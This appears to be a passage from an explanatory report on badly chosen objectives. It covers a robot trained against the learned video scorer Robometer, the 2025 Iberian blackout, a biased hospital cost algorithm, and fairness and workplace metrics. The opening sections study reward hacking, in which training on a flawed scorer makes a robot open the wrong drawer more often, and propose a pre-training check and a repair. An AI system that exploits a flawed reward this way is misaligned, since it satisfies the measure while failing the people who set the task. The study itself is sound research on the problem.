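Robometer passed two checks that engineers commonly make before they trust a learned scorer. It gave successes higher scores than failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training.

The usual measure of how well a scorer separates successes from failures is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1. On the untrained policy's runs, Robometer's AUROC was .850. But most of the failures were runs in which the robot hardly moved any drawer, and those are easy to recognise. Against them, the AUROC was .914. Against wrong-drawer runs it was only .539, little better than guessing. Wrong-drawer runs were 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so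 the overall figure is

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Because the common failures were easy to detect, the overall score hid poor detection of rare but important ones. In a second set of simulated runs with a different starting policy, Robometer had an overall AUROC of .813, even though it tended to score wrong-drawer runs above successes (AUROC .372).

Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer responded to. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell almost to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than runs that had opened the top one. Robometer had learned to recognise a drawer opening, but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward had the same flaw, and gave wrong-drawer runs an average of about 4.8 out of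 5, the same as successful runs.

The training examples may explain this. A video of an entirely different task teaches a model to recognise the kind of task, but to tell the two drawers apart it would need videos of the same action on the neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples. They also report that Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object, and had shown that this reinforced the behaviour in training. The new finding was that success rose alongside this behaviour.

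### How training multiplies the mistake

A simple formula explains why both outcomes rose. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the original policy, and that β sets the size of the penalty. In the best solution, each kind of run has

$$\text{new frequency} \;\propto\; \text{old frequency} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}.$$

A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation.

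In an example with round numbers close to those in the drawer experiment, the robot succeeds in 17% of runs, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. Successes and wrong openings both score 0.6, and other failures score 0.2. With β at 0.4, the multiplier is *e*^1.5, or about 4.48, for the first two outcomes and *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, for other failures. Multiplying the percentages by these gives weights of 76, 63 and 114, which add up to 253. Successes rise to 76/253, or about 30%, wrong openings rise to about 25%, and other failures fall to about 45%.

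The table shows what happens with other scores and other values of β.

| Score for success, wrong drawer, other failure | β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4 | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05 | 14% | 86% | Under 1% |
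| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 36% | 11% | 53% |

Under gentle optimisation, wrong openings become more common if they score above the average run, even if they score below successes. The average is low because most runs are clumsy failures. It is 0.32 in the example, and in the experiment Robometer's mean score was also 0.32 for all runs, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong openings.

If wrong openings do score slightly higher than successes, stronger optimisation first raises the success rate and then lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues explained this pattern with geometry. Luo and colleagues observed the eventual low success rate in a simpler set-up where training only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the policy. In one such experiment, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 runs while wrong openings rose from 8 to 54.

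The formula only approximates ordinary training, because it accounts for changes in how often the robot does things it already does, while real training also creates new behaviour. Applied to the recorded runs, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong openings by 7.2. Over eight training runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong openings by 10.2.

### A check before training

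Engineers can use the formula before training because it needs only the original policy's runs. They run the policy, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the proposed reward. If wrong-object runs score higher on average than the runs they are compared with, training will probably make them more common. In the experiments, this check took 120 to 512 runs, few enough for a person to label from video, while a single round of training took 5,040.

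The researchers tested the check on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and its predictions were all correct. They had made seven of the nine before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a slightly different red cube alone. The robot tended to pick a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the share of runs with wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training reduced that share from 18% to zero and raised the success rate to 88%.

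The stacking task also shows that the check requires judgement about which runs to compare. After the swap, wrong stacks scored about 0.52, more than the average run (0.34) but less than right stacks (0.73). The comparison with right stacks was the relevant one, because the robot was in effect choosing between two cubes, not deciding whether to stack at all. An engineer who had compared wrong stacks with the average run would have rejected a reward that worked well.

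A more basic limit of the check is that someone must think of a wrong outcome before anyone can label it. This is easy when the likely mistake is choosing the drawer next to the right one, but in a cluttered kitchen it is as hard as listing everything a robot should not knock over. The evidence also comes from one team and two tasks.

### Putting the other drawers back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the damage, so the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated run, their program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the video frames, and gives them to Robometer. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut.

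The average score for wrong openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only slightly. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong openings by 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the cube task, wrong stacks disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

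A simpler rule gave no reward to any run in which an object not mentioned in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre. The original policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successful runs, so nearly all of them would have earned no reward. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 runs, down from 88.

The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, though the trained policy can then run on a real robot. Because the program moves other objects back before Robometer scores the run, a robot that opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase gets the same score as one that leaves the vase standing. The repair removes the credit for handling the wrong object but adds no penalty for damaging it, so a designer who wants to prevent such damage still needs a separate reward term or a constraint.

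### Learned scorers or handwritten rewards

These experiments favour measuring the outcome directly where a person or machine can do so. A robot arm trained on people's judgements performed better than one trained with RoboReward, and the simulator's completion signal led to more success and fewer wrong openings than Robometer. That signal was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1. It didn't include the upper drawer, so the robot earned nothing for opening that drawer by mistake.

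Most tasks are hard to measure. A sensor on one drawer is cheap, but a household robot would need one for every cupboard, cup and towel, and no short formula defines a well-folded shirt. Researchers accept the errors of a learned scorer because it can cover thousands of tasks without new code.

Those errors are harder to find than errors in a formula. An engineer can work out on paper how much reward a handwritten formula gives for a crash or for opening the wrong drawer, as the driving audits did, and can do the same with the code GPT-4 wrote for Eureka. With Robometer, the only way to find out is to score videos of the mistake. The benchmark result from Lee and colleagues is useful, since an inaccurate scorer trains a poor robot. But RoboReward came first on that benchmark and still led the robot to open the wrong drawer more often, another case of low prediction error leading to a bad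 policy.

Learned scorers also complicate the perfect-sensing test. A robot with flawless cameras, trained to maximise Robometer's score, would still have learned to open either drawer, so the robot's objective was at fault. But that objective was wrong because of a perception failure in the scorer, which did not recognise the correct behaviour its developers wanted. Either way, the repair has to be made in the scorer rather than the robot's cameras.

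All the CriticHack trials took place in a laboratory, where choosing the wrong drawer did no harm. They measure how training spreads a mistake, not how often robots trained this way have caused damage in homes or factories. The same mistake would matter more if the drawers held different medicines, or if the robot were choosing which of two valves to turn. Schroeder and colleagues warn that even a scorer that is hard to exploit does not replace a robot's safety mechanisms, and that physical robots need external constraints, monitoring and validation. For example, a limit on gripping force works even if the scorer misidentifies what the robot is holding.

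## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the control mode of power plants

A power grid depends on thousands of separately owned machines, each with its own settings. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. Restoring it took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. At least seven people died from indirect consequences, three of them poisoned by carbon monoxide from emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

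ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, "not a single root cause". None of those factors was a fault in a learning system, and many of the controllers involved did what their settings required.

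### Active power, reactive power and voltage

Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains active and reactive power for readers without a technical background. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as heating a kettle. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment and does no work on average. The coils in a motor, for example, store energy in a magnetic field as the alternating current rises and return it as the current falls. Capacitors store and return energy at the opposite moments, so they can supply what coils take. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it.

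Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so a grid needs equipment in every region that can absorb or produce it. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, while a lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs, which raises the voltage.

In a conventional power station, an automatic regulator continuously adjusts the generator's reactive power to hold the voltage steady. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through electronic inverters, which can do the same job. In Spain, however, a 2014 royal decree required these plants to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to active power. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, explained that the reactive power the plants absorbed therefore depended on how much they were generating, not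 on the voltage.

### What a fixed ratio does

Engineers express the ratio as a power factor. If *P* is active power and *Q* is reactive power, then

$$\text{power factor} = \frac{P}{\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}}, \qquad \text{so } \frac{Q}{P} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\text{pf}^2}}{\text{pf}}.$$

With a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive to active power is about 0.2, so a group of plants that generates 1,000 MW absorbs 203 Mvar. If the group cuts its output to 500 MW, it absorbs only 102 Mvar, and the loss of about 100 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use this example to estimate the effect of an actual cut of about 500 MW in the minute before the collapse.

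The value of 0.98 is only illustrative. The first large group of plants to disconnect was generating 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar, a power factor of about 0.91. The 165 Mvar may include absorption by transformers and cables as well as by the plants.

Plants that controlled voltage could have responded to the same cut by absorbing more reactive power. A 2020 Spanish order requires the plants it covers to be able to handle reactive power of up to 30% of their capacity, or 300 Mvar for 1,000 MW of plants. Changing the control mode would therefore have made a difference of up to about 200 Mvar without any new equipment on the grid.

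The fixed ratio fails the perfect-sensing test because a plant with a flawless voltmeter would still have absorbed less reactive power as the voltage rose. The rule was too narrow because it covered the plant's own output but not the state of the surrounding grid.

The rule had been reasonable when large conventional stations dominated the grid and voltages stayed within predictable ranges. But on the day of the blackout in April 2025, wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity, and only ten conventional plants were available to control voltage. That was fewer than usual, because one plant had a fire and its replacement did not connect in time. Few of the ten were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

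### From high voltage to blackout

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten transmission lines, reducing exports and disconnecting some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These measures also raised the voltage, partly because they left the lines more lightly loaded. At 12:32, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV.

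| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
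| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, which completes the separation |

The three losses totalled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. The grid's frequency fell along with generation, and automatic systems disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but here it raised the voltage further, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking these disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

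### How protecting one plant endangers the next

High voltage can damage a plant's equipment, so an overvoltage relay disconnects the plant when the voltage passes a set threshold. This protects the plant, but the plant also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for its neighbours.

A hypothetical example shows how disconnections can spread. Suppose three plants each absorb 100 Mvar, and each loss of 100 Mvar of absorption raises the local voltage by 2 kV. Their relays disconnect them at 420, 422 and 424 kV. If the voltage reaches 420 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 422 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 424 kV and causes the third to disconnect.

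| Event | Voltage afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 418.5 kV | All three plants stay connected |
| Other plants cut output by 500 MW | 420.5 kV | Plant A's relay operates |
| Plant A disconnects | 422.5 kV | Plant B's relay operates |
| Plant B disconnects | 424.5 kV | Plant C's relay operates |
| Plant C disconnects | 426.5 kV | The area has lost all three plants |

If plant A's threshold had been 435 kV, the voltage would have stopped rising at 420.5 kV and all three plants would have stayed connected. No relay in the example malfunctions, so this is the kind of accident that Leveson's systems approach addresses.

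An operator may not know that a relay is about to disconnect equipment, because many relays measure the voltage inside a plant or behind its transformer, where it can be higher than on the transmission network. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the network was at only 417.9 kV.

Albustami and Taha developed a check for this problem. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator switching a line, it calculates the voltage at every relay and predicts which relays would operate before voltage controls could respond. They tested it on four standard grid models and on a larger one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. The check flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' response time. But it needs reliable data on relay settings, and where those data are missing it can only mark the plant as not confirmed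 safe.

### Wrong rules and broken rules

The fixed power factor was one of several causes. Some of the others were also faults in written requirements, while some were failures to follow them.

| Cause | Fault in the requirements | Failure to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants did not respond to voltage | Yes, the law required a fixed power factor | No |
| Little margin between normal voltage and disconnection | Yes, the limits were too close together | No |
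| Conventional plants gave too little support | Yes, no standard for how they respond to fast changes | Yes, at some plants |
| Relays disconnected plants too early | Yes, some settings did not suit the grid's needs | Yes, many settings broke the rules |
| Operators had to switch reactors by hand | No, the equipment was too slow | No |

Spain's voltage limits combined two rules that were harmless separately. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while most of Europe stays between 380 and 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spanish plants had to remain connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore disconnect at the top of the permitted range without breaking any rule.

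Conventional plants had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. A plant could comply and still miss that value for six hours a day, including when matching it mattered most. The mean temperature in the cold store hid dangerous swings in the same way. Some plants did not reach even 75%, and they faced no financial penalty.

The shunt reactors were a different kind of problem, because the operators wanted the right outcome but could not act in time. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to decide to connect the rest and then do it manually, which was too slow for the final 38 seconds. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

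The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. That reserve could have come from conventional plants or reactors as well as from renewable plants, so the blackout in Spain and Portugal cannot be attributed to the fixed power factor alone. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, and no generator disconnected before 12:33:18. This is some evidence that voltage control helps, but Portugal also limits voltage to 420 kV, which is lower than Spain's limit, so the control mode does not fully explain the difference.

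There is stronger evidence against the popular explanation that the blackout was caused by a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with Europe even with much more inertia.

There is still a dispute over who broke which rules. In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies over possible breaches of electricity law. Bialek wrote in August that the outcome of the proceedings was not yet known.

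### Spain's move to voltage control

The panel recommended that generators switch from a fixed power factor to voltage control wherever possible. It also recommended automatic reactors, a voltage range of 380 to 420 kV, and checks on protection settings.

CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) explains that Red Eléctrica proposed revising Spain's voltage rules in July 2021. The regulator wanted to study technical questions and European requirements for market-based services, and it ran pilot projects before adopting new rules in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Under the new rules, renewable plants still had a basic duty to hold a fixed power factor, and following real-time voltage instructions was voluntary.

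In September 2025, Red Eléctrica reported an increase in rapid voltage swings, which it linked to abrupt changes in plants' output. Spain responded by limiting how quickly many plants could change their output. The limits slow changes in reactive power but leave its fixed ratio to active power in place, so they address only part of the problem.

The voluntary service began on 17 March 2026. Its payments are also an objective, because plant owners respond to them, and under the first version solar plants could lose less money at night by refusing to provide reactive power than by providing it. To provide it at night, their inverters have to draw active power from the grid, equal to at least 5% of the reactive power. At an electricity price of €60 per megawatt-hour, each megavar-hour would cost about €3 in energy and earn €1, a loss of €2, while the penalty for refusing would be €1. Some plants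 stopped providing the service when they were not generating.

CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) changed the prices. In the same example, the plant would earn €8.45 per megavar-hour, enough to cover equipment wear as well as energy, and would pay 1.2 times that amount for failing to deliver. Payment for daytime service doubled to €2. The regulator also created a simpler option for plants that can hold a fixed voltage or a fixed amount of reactive power but can't receive instructions in real time. Red Eléctrica can change their targets by email with at least four hours' notice. Such a plant could respond to a sudden rise in voltage if it had a voltage target, but not if it had a reactive power target.

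By 22 June 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 22 gigawatts (GW) of plants for the real-time service, out of a possible 63 GW. Only 8 GW of the approved capacity was renewable, cogeneration or waste plants. By late October, 18 months after the blackout, the renewable figure had reached 15 GW out of a potential 32.5 GW, or 46%, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). An approved plant has passed the technical tests but is not necessarily controlling voltage at every moment.

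Voltage control can cause its own problems if plants respond badly to each other. Bialek warns that engineers understand individual inverters well but not how thousands of them behave together. The first oscillation on 28 April came from the controls of a single renewable plant. Testing each plant separately before approval is necessary, but it can't rule out a fault that appears only when many plants control voltage on the same grid.

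## How physical harm from objectives relates to social harm from metrics, 2019–2026

Spain's fixed power factor concerned real and reactive power. Critics also blame badly chosen objectives for social harms, in which software misjudges people, for instance by rejecting a qualified applicant or leaving a sick patient without help. Research on these harms developed largely apart from control engineering and has its own vocabulary. Its standard example, from American health care, has a fault closely resembling the one in the cold store.

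### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

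The health systems wanted the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care. But the algorithm predicted medical costs. Sicker people generally cost more, but at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, mistrust and doctors' behaviour all contribute to the gap. The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet at the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

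An invented pair of patients shows why better prediction would not help.

| | Chronic conditions | Medical costs next year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | $9,000 |
| Patient B | 4 | $8,000 |

If the programme has one place left, a ranking by cost gives it to A, although B is sicker. A perfect forecast of costs would do the same, so the algorithm fails the perfect-sensing test. Its actual forecasts were already fairly consistent between Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Checking the algorithm only against its own target would therefore have revealed little wrong with it.

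The repair also resembles those in control engineering, because it changed the target and kept the learning method. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
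| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A designer could defend any of the three targets, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

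The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a different target can achieve.

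Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as need, intelligence or the effectiveness of a teacher. They call such a thing a construct, and how well a measure captures it is the measure's construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair outcomes of software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. They divide validity into seven aspects and apply five of them to the use of cost as a measure of need. In the table, the entries for convergent and hypothesis validity are inferences from the hospital data.

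| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people tend to cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures? | Broadly, as cost rises with the number of illnesses |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, unequal access, and through it race |
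| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the model? | Poorly, since equal scores went with unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Poorly, as it understates a known gap in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Fewer Black patients get extra care |

Reliability, unlike validity, concerns whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models used as judges, connects reliability with random errors and validity with systematic ones. Averaging many readings removes random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. In the cold store, averaging a hundred good thermometers would give the controller a very reliable mean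 temperature but would not keep the food from spoiling.

Engineers could use the same seven questions for robots. Robometer, the model that scores robots from video, had reasonable convergent validity because its scores mostly agreed with whether the robot had succeeded. It lacked discriminant validity because its scores also rose when the robot opened the wrong drawer. Asking what else might raise the score would have given an engineer a reason to test the neighbouring drawer before training.

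Researchers disagree about how much such an assessment would have achieved in the hospital case. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Under Jacobs and Wallach's framework, it would have failed. The conclusions differ largely because they start from different constructs. Cost measures use of care fairly well but need for care poorly, so someone has to decide which of the two matters before testing.

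### When people react to the measure

A well-chosen measure of people can also go wrong once it is in use. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model means optimising a metric, so Goodhart's law is a risk from the outset. One of their examples is a waiting-time target for English emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

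Thomas and Uminsky distinguish their cases, which mix human and algorithmic behaviour, from reward hacking, which usually refers to the behaviour of an algorithm alone. Hospital managers can react to a target, unlike food in a cold store. But some technical systems also include people who react. The owners of Spanish solar plants, for example, stopped providing voltage control at night when the payments made it cheaper to refuse.

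The paper recommends using several metrics instead of one, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects most. Using several metrics is difficult in a controller. A manager can consider seven indicators before deciding, but a driverless car has to pick one action many times a second, so its designers must weight or rank the indicators. Qualitative evidence is easier to use. School districts' complaints, for example, alerted regulators to violations that Waymo's crash statistics could not show.

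### The case for keeping them apart

Even if the faults have the same form, there are good reasons to treat physical harm separately from social harm rather than rely on one theory and one set of methods for both.

Physical harm is usually easier to notice than social harm. People knew within minutes that the Iberian grid had collapsed, but a patient who missed a place in a care programme had no way of knowing that a healthier patient had taken it. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias only by comparing thousands of records. They also note that companies rarely give outsiders access to the data behind a working algorithm.

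Once noticed, however, the social harm was easier to trace to an objective. The hospital researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, as well as data on the patients' later health, whereas nobody outside Waymo has comparable information about its taxis.

People also agree more about what counts as physical failure than about what counts as fair. Nobody defends spoiled food or a crushed hand as a good result. The best-known dispute about fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and White defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. An invented example shows how both statements can be true.

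| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Number who reoffend | 60 | 20 |
| Number labelled high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Others wrongly labelled high-risk | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, so the program is fair by Northpointe's standard. But among people who will not reoffend, those in Group 1 are six times as likely to get the label as those in Group 2. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no program with realistic errors can satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were using mathematics to argue about values, a disagreement that more accurate engineering would not settle.

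Engineering methods are possible because people agree on what counts as failure. A falsification tool needs a limit to test against, and a control barrier function needs a boundary, such as 2 m from a person. Engineers can specify these limits because most control quantities can be measured directly, like height, which is Jacobs and Wallach's example. But even height involves choices. If a designer sets a kitchen countertop by standing height, someone in a wheelchair may be unable to use it, even if the measurements are accurate.

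### Who bears the cost of a weight

The opposing argument is that an objective for a machine also distributes benefits and burdens among people. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) say that choosing to capture everything in a model and an objective function is political. They distinguish two situations that designers tend to confuse: normative uncertainty, where a right standard exists and the machine has to learn it, and normative indeterminacy, where the people concerned have not yet agreed on a standard for it to learn.

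Inverse reward design addresses only normative uncertainty, because it assumes that one of the robot's candidate rewards is the intended one. If passengers want a faster car and residents want a slower one, there is no single intended reward for more evidence to identify.

Suppose that driverless taxis, each carrying one passenger, pass a school 1,000 times a day, and that slowing down would add ten seconds to each trip. The passengers would lose about 2.8 hours a day in total, or $56 if an hour is worth $20. Suppose also that slowing down would prevent one serious injury per 20 million passes. If a serious injury is priced at $1 million, this would be worth $50 a day, and a planner that maximises total net benefit would keep the higher speed. At $1.2 million per injury, it would be worth $60 a day, and the planner would slow the taxis down.

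The sum does not show that the passengers save time while the children bear the risk. The driving audits proposed counting the harms and benefits to everyone a trip affects. This would at least include the children, but a total still does not show who gains and who loses. An average can also hide this, as average speed did when simulated cars blocked a slip road.

Dobbe and colleagues ask whether people affected by a system can leave it (exit) or change it (voice). A passenger who dislikes a taxi's driving can take a bus, but a child crossing the road cannot opt out, so the child's family needs a voice in how the taxi drives, through a regulator or a school district. The paper also draws on Leveson's systems approach, so its criticism of narrow technical specifications comes partly from safety engineering.

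Gilbert (2022) considers harms beyond crashes in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that even electric driverless cars could raise greenhouse gas emissions if they made traffic so efficient that roads carried twice as many cars. Designers tend to treat such effects as out of scope. Gilbert sorts them into technical problems, where engineers only need to implement a solution, sociotechnical problems, where control needs further justification, and social problems, which lack an agreed definition. For instance, a car's direct effect on air quality can be measured clearly, while the harm from mining cobalt for its battery also involves supply chains and politics.

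The proposal is hard to apply because a car company controls its planner but not the housing market. Its engineers could not test or finish a specification that had to account for every effect on a city. Gilbert accepts that private companies should not dictate public policy and that it is unclear how they and governments should coordinate. The proposal is therefore more useful for deciding which choices need public discussion than for writing a cost function.

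A more modest proposal is for designers to document their design choices. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses social media, vehicles and energy infrastructure together, and identifies four risky choices: how far ahead a system looks, how its rewards are defined, what information is left out, and how many agents are trained. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the proposal into a document that designers update whenever they change what a system optimises or learn how it behaves in use. Its examples include a traffic controller.

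Such a report would help fill in the incomplete descriptions that the driving audits found. It would also give investigators a record of when and why a priority changed, which the public lacks for Waymo's August 2025 release. But a company can document a bad weight thoroughly and still use it, so the report's value depends on whether anyone outside the design team reads it and can object.

### Warehouse robots and work quotas

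Amazon's warehouses are a test of both positions because they combine objectives for machines and for people. In many of them, robots carry shelves to stations where workers stand and pick out items. The robots' software deals with positions and speeds, and managers judge the workers partly by how fast they work.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. A likely explanation is that the robots spare workers long walks and some dangerous tasks, but also let them repeat the same movements faster. Even a robot with perfect sensors that never touches anyone could set a pace that injures workers' shoulders.

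In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, under Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff also described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries and recommended changes that the company did not adopt. Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and that a second internal team had found Soteria's conclusions invalid. It added that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States had fallen by 28% since 2019.

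Amazon also denies having fixed quotas, but California's labour commissioner fined it $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. The company contested the fine.

The 30% gap and the 28% fall are compatible, because a company can improve and still be worse than average. Neither figure isolates the effect of a quota. Amazon's warehouses may also differ from others in staff turnover, the goods they handle and how thoroughly they record injuries. Comparing the same warehouses before and after a change in the required pace would provide much better evidence.

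These injuries are physical, but they lack the features that are supposed to make physical harm easier to deal with. They show up more clearly in statistics than in any single event, and the company and its critics disagree about what causes them and whether the pace of work is acceptable or hazardous. The hospital algorithm is a case of social harm that also has a physical side. Black patients had higher blood pressure than White patients with the same scores, by a margin that implies 7.6% higher mortality. The kind of objective a system has therefore doesn't determine whether the harm is physical or social.

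| | Physical or operational harm | Social harm |
|---|---|---|
| Objective refers to things | Food spoils in a cold store | A wheelchair user can't use a standard countertop |
| Objective scores people | A work quota strains workers' backs | A recruiting tool marks down women |

The cold store is the clearest case for treating the two kinds of harm separately. Its owner pays for the electricity and loses money if the food spoils, so the owner can set the weights alone. Deliberation among stakeholders would do little to improve a limit of 7°C. That changes if the owner might sell half-spoiled food, because customers would then bear a risk that saves the owner money. For the same reason, the owner of a taxi fleet should not decide alone how long its cars wait behind a school bus.

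Whether outsiders need a say depends more on who gains and who bears the risk than on whether the harm is physical. Once a limit is set, engineers can test it like any other.

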